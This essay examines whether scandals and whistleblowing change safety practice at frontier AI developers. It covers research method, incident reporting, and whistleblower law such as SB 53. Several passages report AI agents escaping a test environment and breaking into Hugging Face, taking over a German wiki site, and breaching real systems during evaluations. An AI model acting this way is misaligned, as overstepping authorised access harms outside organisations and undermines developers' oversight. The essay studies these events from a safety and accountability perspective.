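# How scandals and whistleblowing affect safety practices at AI developers

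## The question, and how a disclosure could change a company

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees often learn of a danger in those models before anyone else does. Most who speak up tell a manager, and a few resign over it or talk to a journalist. Occasionally, an AI system does something that outsiders notice by themselves. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether any of this makes the companies safer.

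Two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no new security protocols followed. This account comes from a September 2026 New York Times investigation, carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. In July, months after the emails, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in became world news. On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had extended its monitoring to every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning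 run in which its stronger models use tools.

Public embarrassment may well have worked where the private warning failed, but the order of events does not prove it.

### What else happened that summer

OpenAI gives other reasons for the change besides the break-in. It cites rapid progress in its internal research and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. One part of the new monitoring had a separate trigger. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it then began to require monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools, including outside training and evaluation. OpenAI could have taken that step without any scandal. It had also been monitoring the work it thought riskiest before July, so the change expanded an existing practice, which the company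 might have expanded somewhat anyway.

The effect of publicity is also hard to separate from the effect of the break-in itself. Hugging Face described the attack in a public post on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. According to The Decoder, which draws on a Reuters timeline, OpenAI realised the agents were its own only the following weekend, when employees found clues in internal logs. The company therefore learned what had happened and faced the public consequences within days. An executive who ordered more monitoring in late July may have been reacting to the logs, the press coverage or both, and probably could not have said how much each mattered.

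The company's ordinary security followed a similar sequence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes staff complaints to leadership and the board dating from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. According to one insider, a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August 2026. That was the month after the break-in and the same month as the Astra finding.

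Reporters went looking for ignored warnings at OpenAI because something had gone wrong there. When a manager reads a worried email and fixes the problem, there is usually no accident and no article, so a list of famous warnings will make internal reports look less effective than they are.

### The counterfactual

A before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate the effect of a bad review. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a restaurant's kitchen is filthy, and in May the kitchen is spotless. If the owner had booked an April refit in January, the kitchen would have been clean in May even without the review. Suppose instead that the restaurant lost its only careful cook in April, and in May the kitchen is as dirty as it was in March. The review may still have done a lot of good by preventing the kitchen from getting worse.

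To measure the review's effect, we would compare the restaurant in May with the same restaurant in May without the review. Likewise, the effect of an event at a company is the difference between what happened and what would have happened there without the event, which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every estimate depends on finding a substitute for it.

For OpenAI, the comparison depends on which event one imagines removing. Without the break-in, the company would still have had a worrying new model and two employees whose warning had, by their account, changed nothing. If the break-in had happened without the publicity, the company might never have learned that its agents were responsible, because the public post led people to check the logs. The second comparison is the relevant one for whistleblowing, because a whistleblower usually brings publicity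 (or a regulator's attention) to a danger that already exists.

### The events and the outcomes

Whistleblowing is when a current or former insider tells someone who can act, inside or outside the company, about wrongdoing or danger. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (Al-Thani and Wright, 2026), a review of research on banks and other financial firms, quotes a similar definition from Transparency International that expressly includes hazardous activities as well as illegal ones. Including hazards is important for AI because much of what worries staff breaks no law.

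Three kinds of event can start a change at a company:

- An internal report is a concern that someone raises with managers, a board or a company hotline and does not make public. The two employees' emails are an example.
- A scandal is an incident or disclosure that draws wide public criticism, whoever revealed it. Hugging Face's staff were outsiders, so the July break-in was a scandal without a whistleblower.
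- A protest departure is a resignation that the person leaving publicly attributes to the company's conduct.

*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, recounts that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said publicly that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. His departure was both a protest and whistleblowing. Many exits are harder to classify. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI's referees are leaving the pitch?* lists safety researchers who left several developers by early 2026 and notes that they did not always cite ethics as the sole reason. An engineer who leaves in disgust but says nothing looks the same to outsiders as one who moves to a rival for more money, with no protest intended.

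A disclosure could change incident reporting, staff retention and safety practice. Incident reporting comes first because a company can hardly fix problems that nobody records. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its authorised limits, and the reporting rate is the share of incidents that someone records or discloses. The number of reported incidents can rise because the danger has grown or because people have become more candid. Staff retention covers how many people stay and, at least as important here, which people stay. Safety practice is what a developer does to prevent harm, such as testing, monitoring, outside review or delaying a release, and it includes promised measures only once the company carries them out.

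Researchers disagree about when whistleblowing counts as effective. One definition that Al-Thani and Wright report requires that the wrongdoing stop within a reasonable time, at least partly because of the disclosure. Applying it therefore involves considering what would have happened without the disclosure. A looser definition requires only that the organisation open an investigation or change a policy, which OpenAI's August announcement would easily satisfy.

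### Seven ways a disclosure can act on a company

The signs below are predictions from reasoning about motives. They assume that each mechanism acts alone, which it seldom does.

| Mechanism | Reporting rate | Staff retention | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information reaches decision-makers | up | little change | up |
| Fear of regulators and lawsuits | up for required reports, down for candid notes | little change | up |
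| Fear of losing staff and recruits | up | down at first, recovering if the company responds | up |
| Learning from failure | up | little change, or up | up |
| Fear of speaking after a punishment | down | down | down |
| Concealment | down | unclear | down, or unchanged |
| Loss of the most safety-minded people | down | down | down |

In the most innocent case, a disclosure tells the people who can stop a test something that only the people running it knew, and they act on it. At OpenAI, such information may not have reached the right people in time. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet, and that the company later conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". To help information reach those who can act on it, Schuett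 (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends a permanent team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and serves as a contact point for whistleblowers.

But this mechanism works only if the decision-makers did not already know about the problem. The executives who answered the two emails did know of the concern about monitoring. The remedy was not obscure either. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that keeping close tabs on what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". The events of July added proof that the danger was real and consequences for ignoring it.

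After a disclosure, a regulator can impose duties and a court can award damages, so a company that expects either has reason to spend on prevention. Prior warnings weaken the company's legal position because they show that management knew. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, writes that the report of the ignored emails would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the agents' damage. Gary Marcus is a fierce critic of OpenAI, and no ruling supports his forecast. But if executives think he is right, they can either act on warnings or make sure that nobody writes them down. The law can therefore lead to more formal incident reports but fewer frank internal emails, which would have taught everyone more.

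Learning from failure differs from new information in that it changes routines. A manager who reads about a break-in has new information, but the organisation has learned when its engineers build the next test environment differently without being told to. Learning should also raise the reporting rate, since people who have seen one kind of failure know where to look for the next. It can also spread between companies. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had discovered that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such reporting is good for safety, but it makes it harder to use Anthropic as a comparison unaffected by OpenAI's scandal.

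### Punishment and concealment

A company can also respond to exposure by acting against the people it suspects of causing it. In September 2026 a press article described the design of Astra, and OpenAI reportedly treated it as a leak and began an investigation. The investigation ended on October 1, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this, and they write in an open letter that the company's communications about the firings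 had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

Who is right matters little for the mechanism, because the staff who remain cannot see the evidence and will adjust to what they believe happened. If they think the real offence was contact with outside safety groups, they will have less of it, even if the company fired three people for a different reason. Al-Thani and Wright cite evidence that greater expected harm from retaliation suppresses reporting and that stronger protection increases reporting. They also describe a theory of why retaliation happens. A whistleblower tries to gain power over an organisation by persuading its leaders to act against some of their own members, and the leaders can accept that or try to restore the old balance by punishing the whistleblower. If this theory is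 right, leaders are more tempted to retaliate as disclosures become more effective.

A company can conceal incidents without punishing anyone. Managers can restrict access to incident logs, lawyers can tighten contracts, and the company can disclose only what others have already found. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, writes that OpenAI did not disclose an earlier incident in which its agents took over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* likewise notes that the company acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them. But in one of those cases, which involved the software repository RubyGems, insiders suggested that staff had been slow to realise that their AI was responsible. Late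 disclosure can therefore result from ignorance rather than concealment, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Some safety measures also aid concealment. Before OpenAI's recent changes, anyone at the company with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, according to The Indian Express. Restricting this access protects the models from spies, but it also reduces the number of colleagues who might notice that a project has gone wrong.

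### Exit, voice and the fight over recruits

The two remaining mechanisms both involve people leaving, but they have opposite effects. The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members and customers of a declining organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. One of his cases was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though lorries offered a good alternative and competition should have forced it to improve. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about service had already switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained, while public money covered the missing revenue.

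Internal reports are a form of voice. A protest resignation combines exit with a final, public use of voice, and sometimes leaving makes it possible to speak out. Jacob Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears of AI until he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. His post had drawn about 140 million views by the time Alberto wrote about it in *The Singularity Paradox*. Other employees described in the same essay share such fears but bet on voice, staying because they believe things would go worse without them.

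Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that pressure on AI companies works in large part because staff leave or might leave. 80,000 Hours (2026) published his argument in November under a title that calls making trouble for AI companies, from inside or outside, "a real job now". Wiblin calls the record of holding these companies to account "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it, and gives two reasons. Many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies are scared that their staff will conclude that they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the talent they need. He adds that this pressure can work immediately, while legislation takes time.

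Wiblin's own best example is only a partial one. Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft federal AI law, and after heavy criticism it said it would rewrite the clauses that override state laws. The change on paper was smaller than critics wanted, and Wiblin notes that it still did not seem to let states halt dangerous training.

If Wiblin is right, safety practices should improve most where researchers are scarce and can easily find other work. Retention is a poor guide to whether the threat of departures is working, since staff may stay whether the company improves its safety practices or just raises their pay.

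The main reason for doubt comes from his colleague Luisa Rodriguez (2026), who observes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a developer holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and "the best researchers". The fear of losing talent can therefore push a company towards either caution or speed, because some researchers will avoid a reckless company and others will avoid a slow one. Which group matters more to a chief executive is an empirical question, and Wiblin asserts an answer more than he demonstrates it.

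Hirschman's railway example suggests a worse possibility. Say a safety team of 50 includes 20 people who would object in writing to a rushed release. Ten of them resign in protest, and the company replaces them with people who applied despite the news of the resignations and who would not object. The headcount is unchanged, but the number who would object has halved. Internal reports fall, which a complacent manager could take as a sign that things have calmed down. Those who left can still talk to the press, but they no longer see the logs, and what they know goes out of date within months.

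Both accounts can be true of the same company, one after the other. The first few resignations frighten management, but each later one frightens it less and still removes someone who objected. The outcome depends mainly on whether management changes its practices before the people who would have insisted on the changes are gone.

### When the mechanisms cancel

A scandal can have opposing effects that cancel out in the reporting rate. Suppose that before a scandal, a company's monitoring detects 40 percent of incidents and staff report all of those. Afterwards, better monitoring detects 60 percent, but the company also fires someone for leaking, and staff become too nervous to report a third of the incidents they see. The reporting rate is still 40 percent (two thirds of 60 percent). An investigator who looked only at that rate would conclude that the scandal had no effect, although it had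 two large ones. If the company had improved its monitoring without intimidating staff, the rate would have risen to 60 percent.

These effects also appear at different speeds. Fear of a lawsuit can change a policy within a week, while the loss of dissenters shows only when the next hard decision comes up and nobody objects. The same scandal may therefore look helpful after one month and harmful after twelve. The effects also depend on the kind of event. A report that stays inside the company gives managers information and possibly someone to punish, but it cannot frighten recruits who never hear of it. A resignation in protest does frighten recruits, though managers may learn nothing new from it.

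## Listing, classifying and dating the events

An investigator has to fix the rule for including cases before looking at how the companies responded. A list of AI whistleblowers made from memory will start with the famous ones, and many of those are famous because something happened afterwards. One workable rule would include every occasion since January 2023 on which a current or former employee or contractor of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI told a regulator, a court or a journalist about a safety risk, as long as an official record or one of ten named news outlets mentions the disclosure. The investigator then runs the same searches for every company and records each rejected case with the reason.

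Other researchers might choose different companies or outlets, but a disclosure that led to nothing should make the list as easily as one that led to a Senate hearing. Protest departures and scandals without a whistleblower need their own rules, written just as early.

### What to record about each event

Five fields are nearly essential: the company, the channel, the subject, the company's response and any retaliation against the person who spoke. The channel is better recorded as a sequence than as a single value, because people who get no answer from a manager often try a regulator or a reporter next. It is also easy to record incorrectly. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, announced its case collection, it wrote that its six named whistleblowers had all tried internal channels first. But its case page lists two of the six, Frances Haugen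 of Facebook and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, as having used only external channels. Two people who code every case separately and then compare results should catch most such errors.

The subject field should record what the danger was and whether it involved breaking the law, since legal protection for the person who spoke out often depends on this. The investigator also needs to record the date and wording of any announcement the company made in response, and to enter separately what the company then did.

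Retaliation is the hardest field to fill in. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't determine the motive but can record the sequence of events, mark the motive as disputed, and run every later calculation twice, once counting disputed cases as retaliation and once not.

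### Three dates for every event

Each event also needs three dates: when someone first raised the concern inside the company, when the company learned that the matter would become public, and when the public heard of it. The publication date is the easiest to find but often the wrong one to use. Reporters usually ask for comment before they publish, and a company that expects bad press can change a policy in the days before the article appears. An analysis that uses the publication date would then place the change in the "before" period and fail to attribute it to the article.

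The date chosen for OpenAI's ignored emails determines whether its wider monitoring counts as coming before or after the event. Two employees sent the emails some months before Hugging Face made the break-in public on July 16, 2026. OpenAI announced the monitoring on August 18, and the New York Times reported the emails only in September. OpenAI presumably learned that the newspaper had the story a little before it ran.

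If the investigator dates the event from the emails, the "before" period ends months before the break-in. The new monitoring then counts as "after" and is attributed to the emails, although the employees themselves say the emails did not bring it about. If the investigator dates the event from the newspaper article, the "before" period runs into September and already includes the new monitoring. OpenAI then appears to have monitored its tests thoroughly all along, and the article appears to have changed little. Dating the event from July 16 correctly places the new monitoring in the "after" period, but it measures only the response to the break-in, not the effect of the warning.

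The right start date depends on which effect the investigator is measuring. The period for measuring the effect of an internal report should run from the day the employee raised the concern until publicity began, while the period for measuring what publicity added should start on the day the company learned that publicity was coming. If outsiders don't know that day, the investigator can exclude the last few weeks before publication from both periods without losing much information.

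### The collections that exist

For AI, the obvious place to start is AIWI's collection of whistleblowing cases. AIWI found more than 70 and has published 22, choosing those that concerned AI safety risks or frontier developers. Six have named whistleblowers. The other 16 are anonymous, and AIWI summarises them together for March 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of these and xAI for five. Each entry gives the company, jurisdiction, year, channel, concern and outcome, and any support the whistleblower is known to have received.

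AIWI's collection is useful raw material, but an investigator would have to date the events again. AIWI gives only years for the named cases, and one of them, about safety at Tesla, is dated 2021 to "ongoing". It puts Haugen's disclosures about Facebook in 2022, although she testified to the US Senate in October 2021. A before-and-after comparison using AIWI's date would therefore count Facebook's first reactions as part of its behaviour before the disclosures. The collection also leans towards the whistleblowers' side. AIWI invited them to review their entries and did not contact the companies.

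AIWI's main finding is that all six named cases had an impact on the company. But it counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as impact, and a whistleblower well known enough to be listed has almost certainly brought some, so a lower figure was very unlikely. AIWI adds that the effectiveness of the changes is uncertain.

A more systematic dataset comes from outside AI. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020.

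Beri and Baker give a range where the sources left a fact unclear, a practice worth copying. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers faced retaliation, or 20 if all the unclear cases are counted, so they report 57–67 percent. Harassment was the most common form (27–37 percent), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30 percent). Only 13 percent sought anonymity. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one to somebody outside it, so a list that records only one channel per case would give different results depending on which report the coder chose.

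At least 67 percent of the cases involved an organisation that had already been the subject of whistleblowing, and at most 10 percent involved one with no other case before or after. AI developers look similar, given how often OpenAI and xAI recur in AIWI's collection. The months before one disclosure often follow another, so they can't serve as a clean "before" period.

### What a list of famous cases does to an estimate

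Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only whistleblowers who succeeded. They write that it would ideally also include people whose reports had no effect on the wrongdoing, and cases that nobody reported. Sampling only successes is an example of selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the result one is trying to explain.

A list of famous cases can make internal reports look less effective, and going outside the company more effective, than they are. Suppose that in one year 100 employees of AI developers each raise a concern with their managers, and the managers resolve 80 of the concerns. Of the 20 employees whose concerns are not resolved, ten give up and ten go to a journalist or a regulator. Four of those ten force a change and become well known, while the other six get a short article and no response. Internal reports worked in 80 cases out of 100,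 and going outside worked in four out of ten. A list of famous cases would contain only the four, all of which involve a failed internal report and a successful outside one.

The numbers are invented, but the errors will usually run in these directions, and collecting more famous cases doesn't correct them. The 80 successes leave a few emails and perhaps some entries in a company log. Outsiders normally hear of an internal report only when it fails and the person who made it takes the concern elsewhere.

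A sample of successes also can't show what makes a disclosure succeed. If 60 percent of successful whistleblowers faced retaliation, effective disclosures may provoke companies, as the theory in the previous section predicts, but the rate could equally be 60 percent among unsuccessful whistleblowers. Beri and Baker tried to reduce this problem by comparing the early, failed steps in each case with the final, successful step, and by noting what was known about colleagues who kept quiet. This helps with questions about motive, but the sample still has no cases in which the whistleblower ultimately failed.

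Publicity can skew a list of cases, separately from whether the whistleblowing succeeded. Beri and Baker think their 13 percent figure for anonymity is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, since a named person makes a better news story. In AIWI's collection, 16 of the 22 cases (73 percent) are anonymous. The gap probably reflects where each group looked more than how whistleblowers behave. The retaliation figure may be too high for a similar reason, because a dismissal often turns a dispute into news.

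### Events that come in clusters

In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. AIWI lists the letter and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement as one case.

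For measuring effects, it is probably right to group events that happen close together at one company into a single cluster. If a resignation, a leak and a product launch all happen in the same month, they share the same before and after periods. An investigator who counts them separately treats one observation as three and attributes whatever the company did next to each event. The launch belongs in the cluster even though it discloses nothing, because it can also change how many incidents occur and how many people quit.

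A simple rule would merge everything that happens at one company within 60 days, date the cluster from its earliest part and keep a record of the parts. The investigator should then repeat the calculation with 30 and 90 days, since no particular number is correct. Merging makes it impossible to tell which part of the cluster mattered, and it quickly reduces the number of usable events. Under a 90-day rule, the Hugging Face break-in, the report of the ignored emails and the firing of the three safety researchers on October 1 would become a single event.

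### Which reports the law protects

The law also affects which events are listed. An employee who knows that the company cannot legally fire her for calling a regulator is more likely to call one and less likely to call a newspaper. Three legal regimes matter most for frontier developers.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
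| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; all employees for breaches of the law | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, board members | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks; breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities; breaches of federal law on AI; failure to respond to a serious danger |
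| To whom | Managers, responsible colleagues, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | The company, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | The company, government officials |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Covers AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026 | Still a bill in November 2026 |

Before SB 53, the main protection for these employees was section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a general statute. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that it protects people who report a breach of a law or regulation, so it is little use to someone worried about a danger that no law forbids. SB 53 partly fills that gap by covering catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident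 where the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

If no law has been broken, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees are protected when they report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself, which prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Contractors have neither protection, although developers often hire them to test models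 for dangerous behaviour.

Critics say that SB 53 protects too few of the people who see the problems. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members, and the San Francisco Public Press traced their removal to amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, after bargaining with industry. The newspaper compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that those protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. SB 53 does protect some reports made before harm occurs, although the newspaper says it doesn't. Covered employees may report a catastrophic risk if they reasonably believe it creates a specific and substantial danger. But the threshold is high enough that, as LawAI points out, a danger to 49 people would fall below it.

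There is a case for the narrower version. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that protecting too many people could lead more of them to use the protection unfairly against companies, and that developers had a legitimate worry about trade secrets. But disclosures to the Attorney General carry much less of that risk than disclosures to the press, so the argument is stronger for limiting where people may report than for limiting who may report.

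Enforcement is uneven too. According to LawAI, the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. That is negligible for a large developer, but a lawsuit could hurt more. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The court therefore has to answer a counterfactual question much like the investigator's.

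In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act adds its own rules to those fields. The Directive protects a much wider range of people than California does, including relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks this could matter in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Its weakness is that the report must concern a breach of the AI Act. The protection also works through the national laws of member states, so it will help staff in Europe most, but most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

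The federal bill would go further than SB 53 in several ways. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced in the Senate on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security that the company had failed to address, with no minimum number of deaths and no requirement that a law was broken. It would also void any contract in which an employee signs these rights away. Bullock and Arnold consider this important because other companies remained free to write such contracts after OpenAI retreated from its own in 2024. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still find gaps in the bill's protections, notably for evaluators hired to test frontier models and for employees who report breaches of state AI law.

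The bill's prospects are unclear. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September 2026 to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A separate House draft would also protect whistleblowers, but Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would override state laws on model development for three years. Critics fear that this would stop states from adopting stronger safety rules.

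All 16 of AIWI's anonymous cases reached the public through journalists, but neither SB 53's new protection nor the federal bill covers talking to journalists. The public will see little of the reports that SB 53 does protect. The act exempts covered employees' reports to the state from public-records requests, and from January 1, 2027 the Attorney General will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share what comes through it with their officers and directors every quarter, but they need not publish it. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the act's definition of a large frontier developer.

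If SB 53 works as intended, some employees who would have gone to the press will instead report to the Attorney General or through their employer's internal channel. Outsiders may then find fewer events even as the number of reports rises. An investigator should mark January 1 and August 2, 2026 as breaks in the series, and record where each whistleblower worked, before drawing conclusions from a year with few known events.

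## Measuring incidents and their reporting

The number of incidents on record at a company depends on the reporting rate as well as on how many happen:

recorded incidents = incidents that occur × reporting rate

Suppose a developer has 40 incidents in the quarter before a scandal and its staff record 25 percent of them, so the log contains 10. In the quarter after the scandal, better safety work reduces the number of incidents to 30, and staff record 60 percent of them, or 18. Recorded incidents have risen by 80 percent even though actual incidents have fallen by a quarter, so anyone who sees only the log will probably conclude that the company has become more dangerous.

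Reports can also fall while incidents rise. If the company had fired someone for speaking up, incidents might have risen to 50 while the reporting rate dropped to 10 percent. The log would then contain five reports, half as many as before, and management could present the drop as progress.

The log contains only one number per quarter, but the formula has two unknowns, so an investigator needs either separate evidence about the reporting rate or a measure that depends on it less.

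### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital researchers ran into this problem decades ago. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) studied drug errors in eight randomly chosen units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Edmondson separately surveyed staff about leadership and teamwork, and 159 of the 289 replied. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors.

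Better-led units had more detected errors. Rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days and had a correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched exactly). Edmondson attributes this to staff in well-led units being more willing to admit mistakes. The best evidence for this comes from comparing errors by how the investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching. For errors that also appeared in the chart review, which depends less on staff candour, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

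A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed the units and ranked them by openness about mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. But the sample was only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledges that her data can't separate errors made from errors detected, so the well-led units may have made fewer mistakes than the others or just as many.

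Edmondson said in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) that these differences are local to groups of roughly four to 20 people and depend on particular doctors and nurse managers. In one of the stricter units, a nurse who had made a mistake said she was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". If AI developers are similar, a firing could silence one safety team while the company's total number of reports keeps rising.

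Larger studies of English hospitals support the link between reporting and openness, though less strongly. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) examined 18 months of incident reports that all of England's acute hospitals sent to a national system. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better ratings for risk management. They also had a smaller share of reports about slips, trips and falls, which suggests that their staff were reporting other kinds of incident more often. Reporting rates had no apparent relationship with mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected.

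Reporting also rose steadily the longer a hospital had been connected to the system. The number of reports under a new scheme can therefore rise for years while safety stays the same, so an increase under a recent AI reporting law may not reflect a change in safety.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million reports from the same system, covering 148 hospital trusts. Trusts where staff said management encouraged reporting had higher reporting rates (a correlation of 0.26), and trusts where staff said management punished people involved in incidents had lower ones (−0.18). These correlations are weak, so openness explains only a little of the variation between trusts. Howell and colleagues again found no link with mortality, and they advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.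 However, mortality is an insensitive test, because the staff who filed the reports judged that only 0.9 percent of incidents had caused severe harm or death.

### Measuring the reporting rate directly

An investigator can estimate the reporting rate by finding incidents independently and checking which of them the organisation recorded. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for hospitals. It found that 299 of 770 patients discharged in October 2018 had suffered harm, then asked their hospitals about the harm events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered about 266 events. They had failed to record 49 percent of these, and the inspector general could not tell whether they had recorded another 16 percent. The reporting rate was therefore between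 35 and 51 percent.

An earlier 2012 study by the same office found that hospitals had missed 86 percent of harm events. HHS OIG takes the difference between the two studies as a sign of improvement. If hospitals had harmed the same number of patients in both periods, they would still have recorded about 2.5 to 3.6 times as many harm events in the second.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions. For 46 percent of the missed events, staff had not considered the event to be harm. A company could likewise change its reporting rate by rewording the form engineers use to record incidents.

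An AI developer could do the equivalent by giving an outside reviewer a random sample of its agents' activity logs. If the reviewer found 20 incidents in the sample and the company had recorded eight of them, the reporting rate would be 40 percent. If the company had recorded 120 incidents that quarter, the estimated total would be 300. Because the sample contains so few incidents, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 19 to 64 percent, so the total could plausibly be between about 190 and 630. The reviewer also can't find incidents that left no trace in the logs.

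Without this kind of access, an investigator can still give a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen with the share of incidents that go unreported. In the opening example, suppose the investigator knows only that the reporting rate was between 20 and 30 percent before the scandal and between 50 and 70 percent after it. From the 10 incidents recorded before the scandal, the investigator can estimate that between 33 and 50 occurred, and from the 18 recorded after it, between 26 and 36. Incidents probably fell, but a small rise from 33 to 36 is also possible.

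### Where AI incident data comes from

Six sources cover incidents at frontier developers. A system card (third row) is a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks.

| Source | Who reports | What counts | Delay | Public, with the company named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly using news articles | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Days to months | Yes, usually |
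| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software that sorts news articles | Harm, with potential dangers listed separately | Depends on the press | Yes, usually |
| Developers' disclosures and system cards | The company | Mostly what the company chooses | Mostly the company's choice | Yes |
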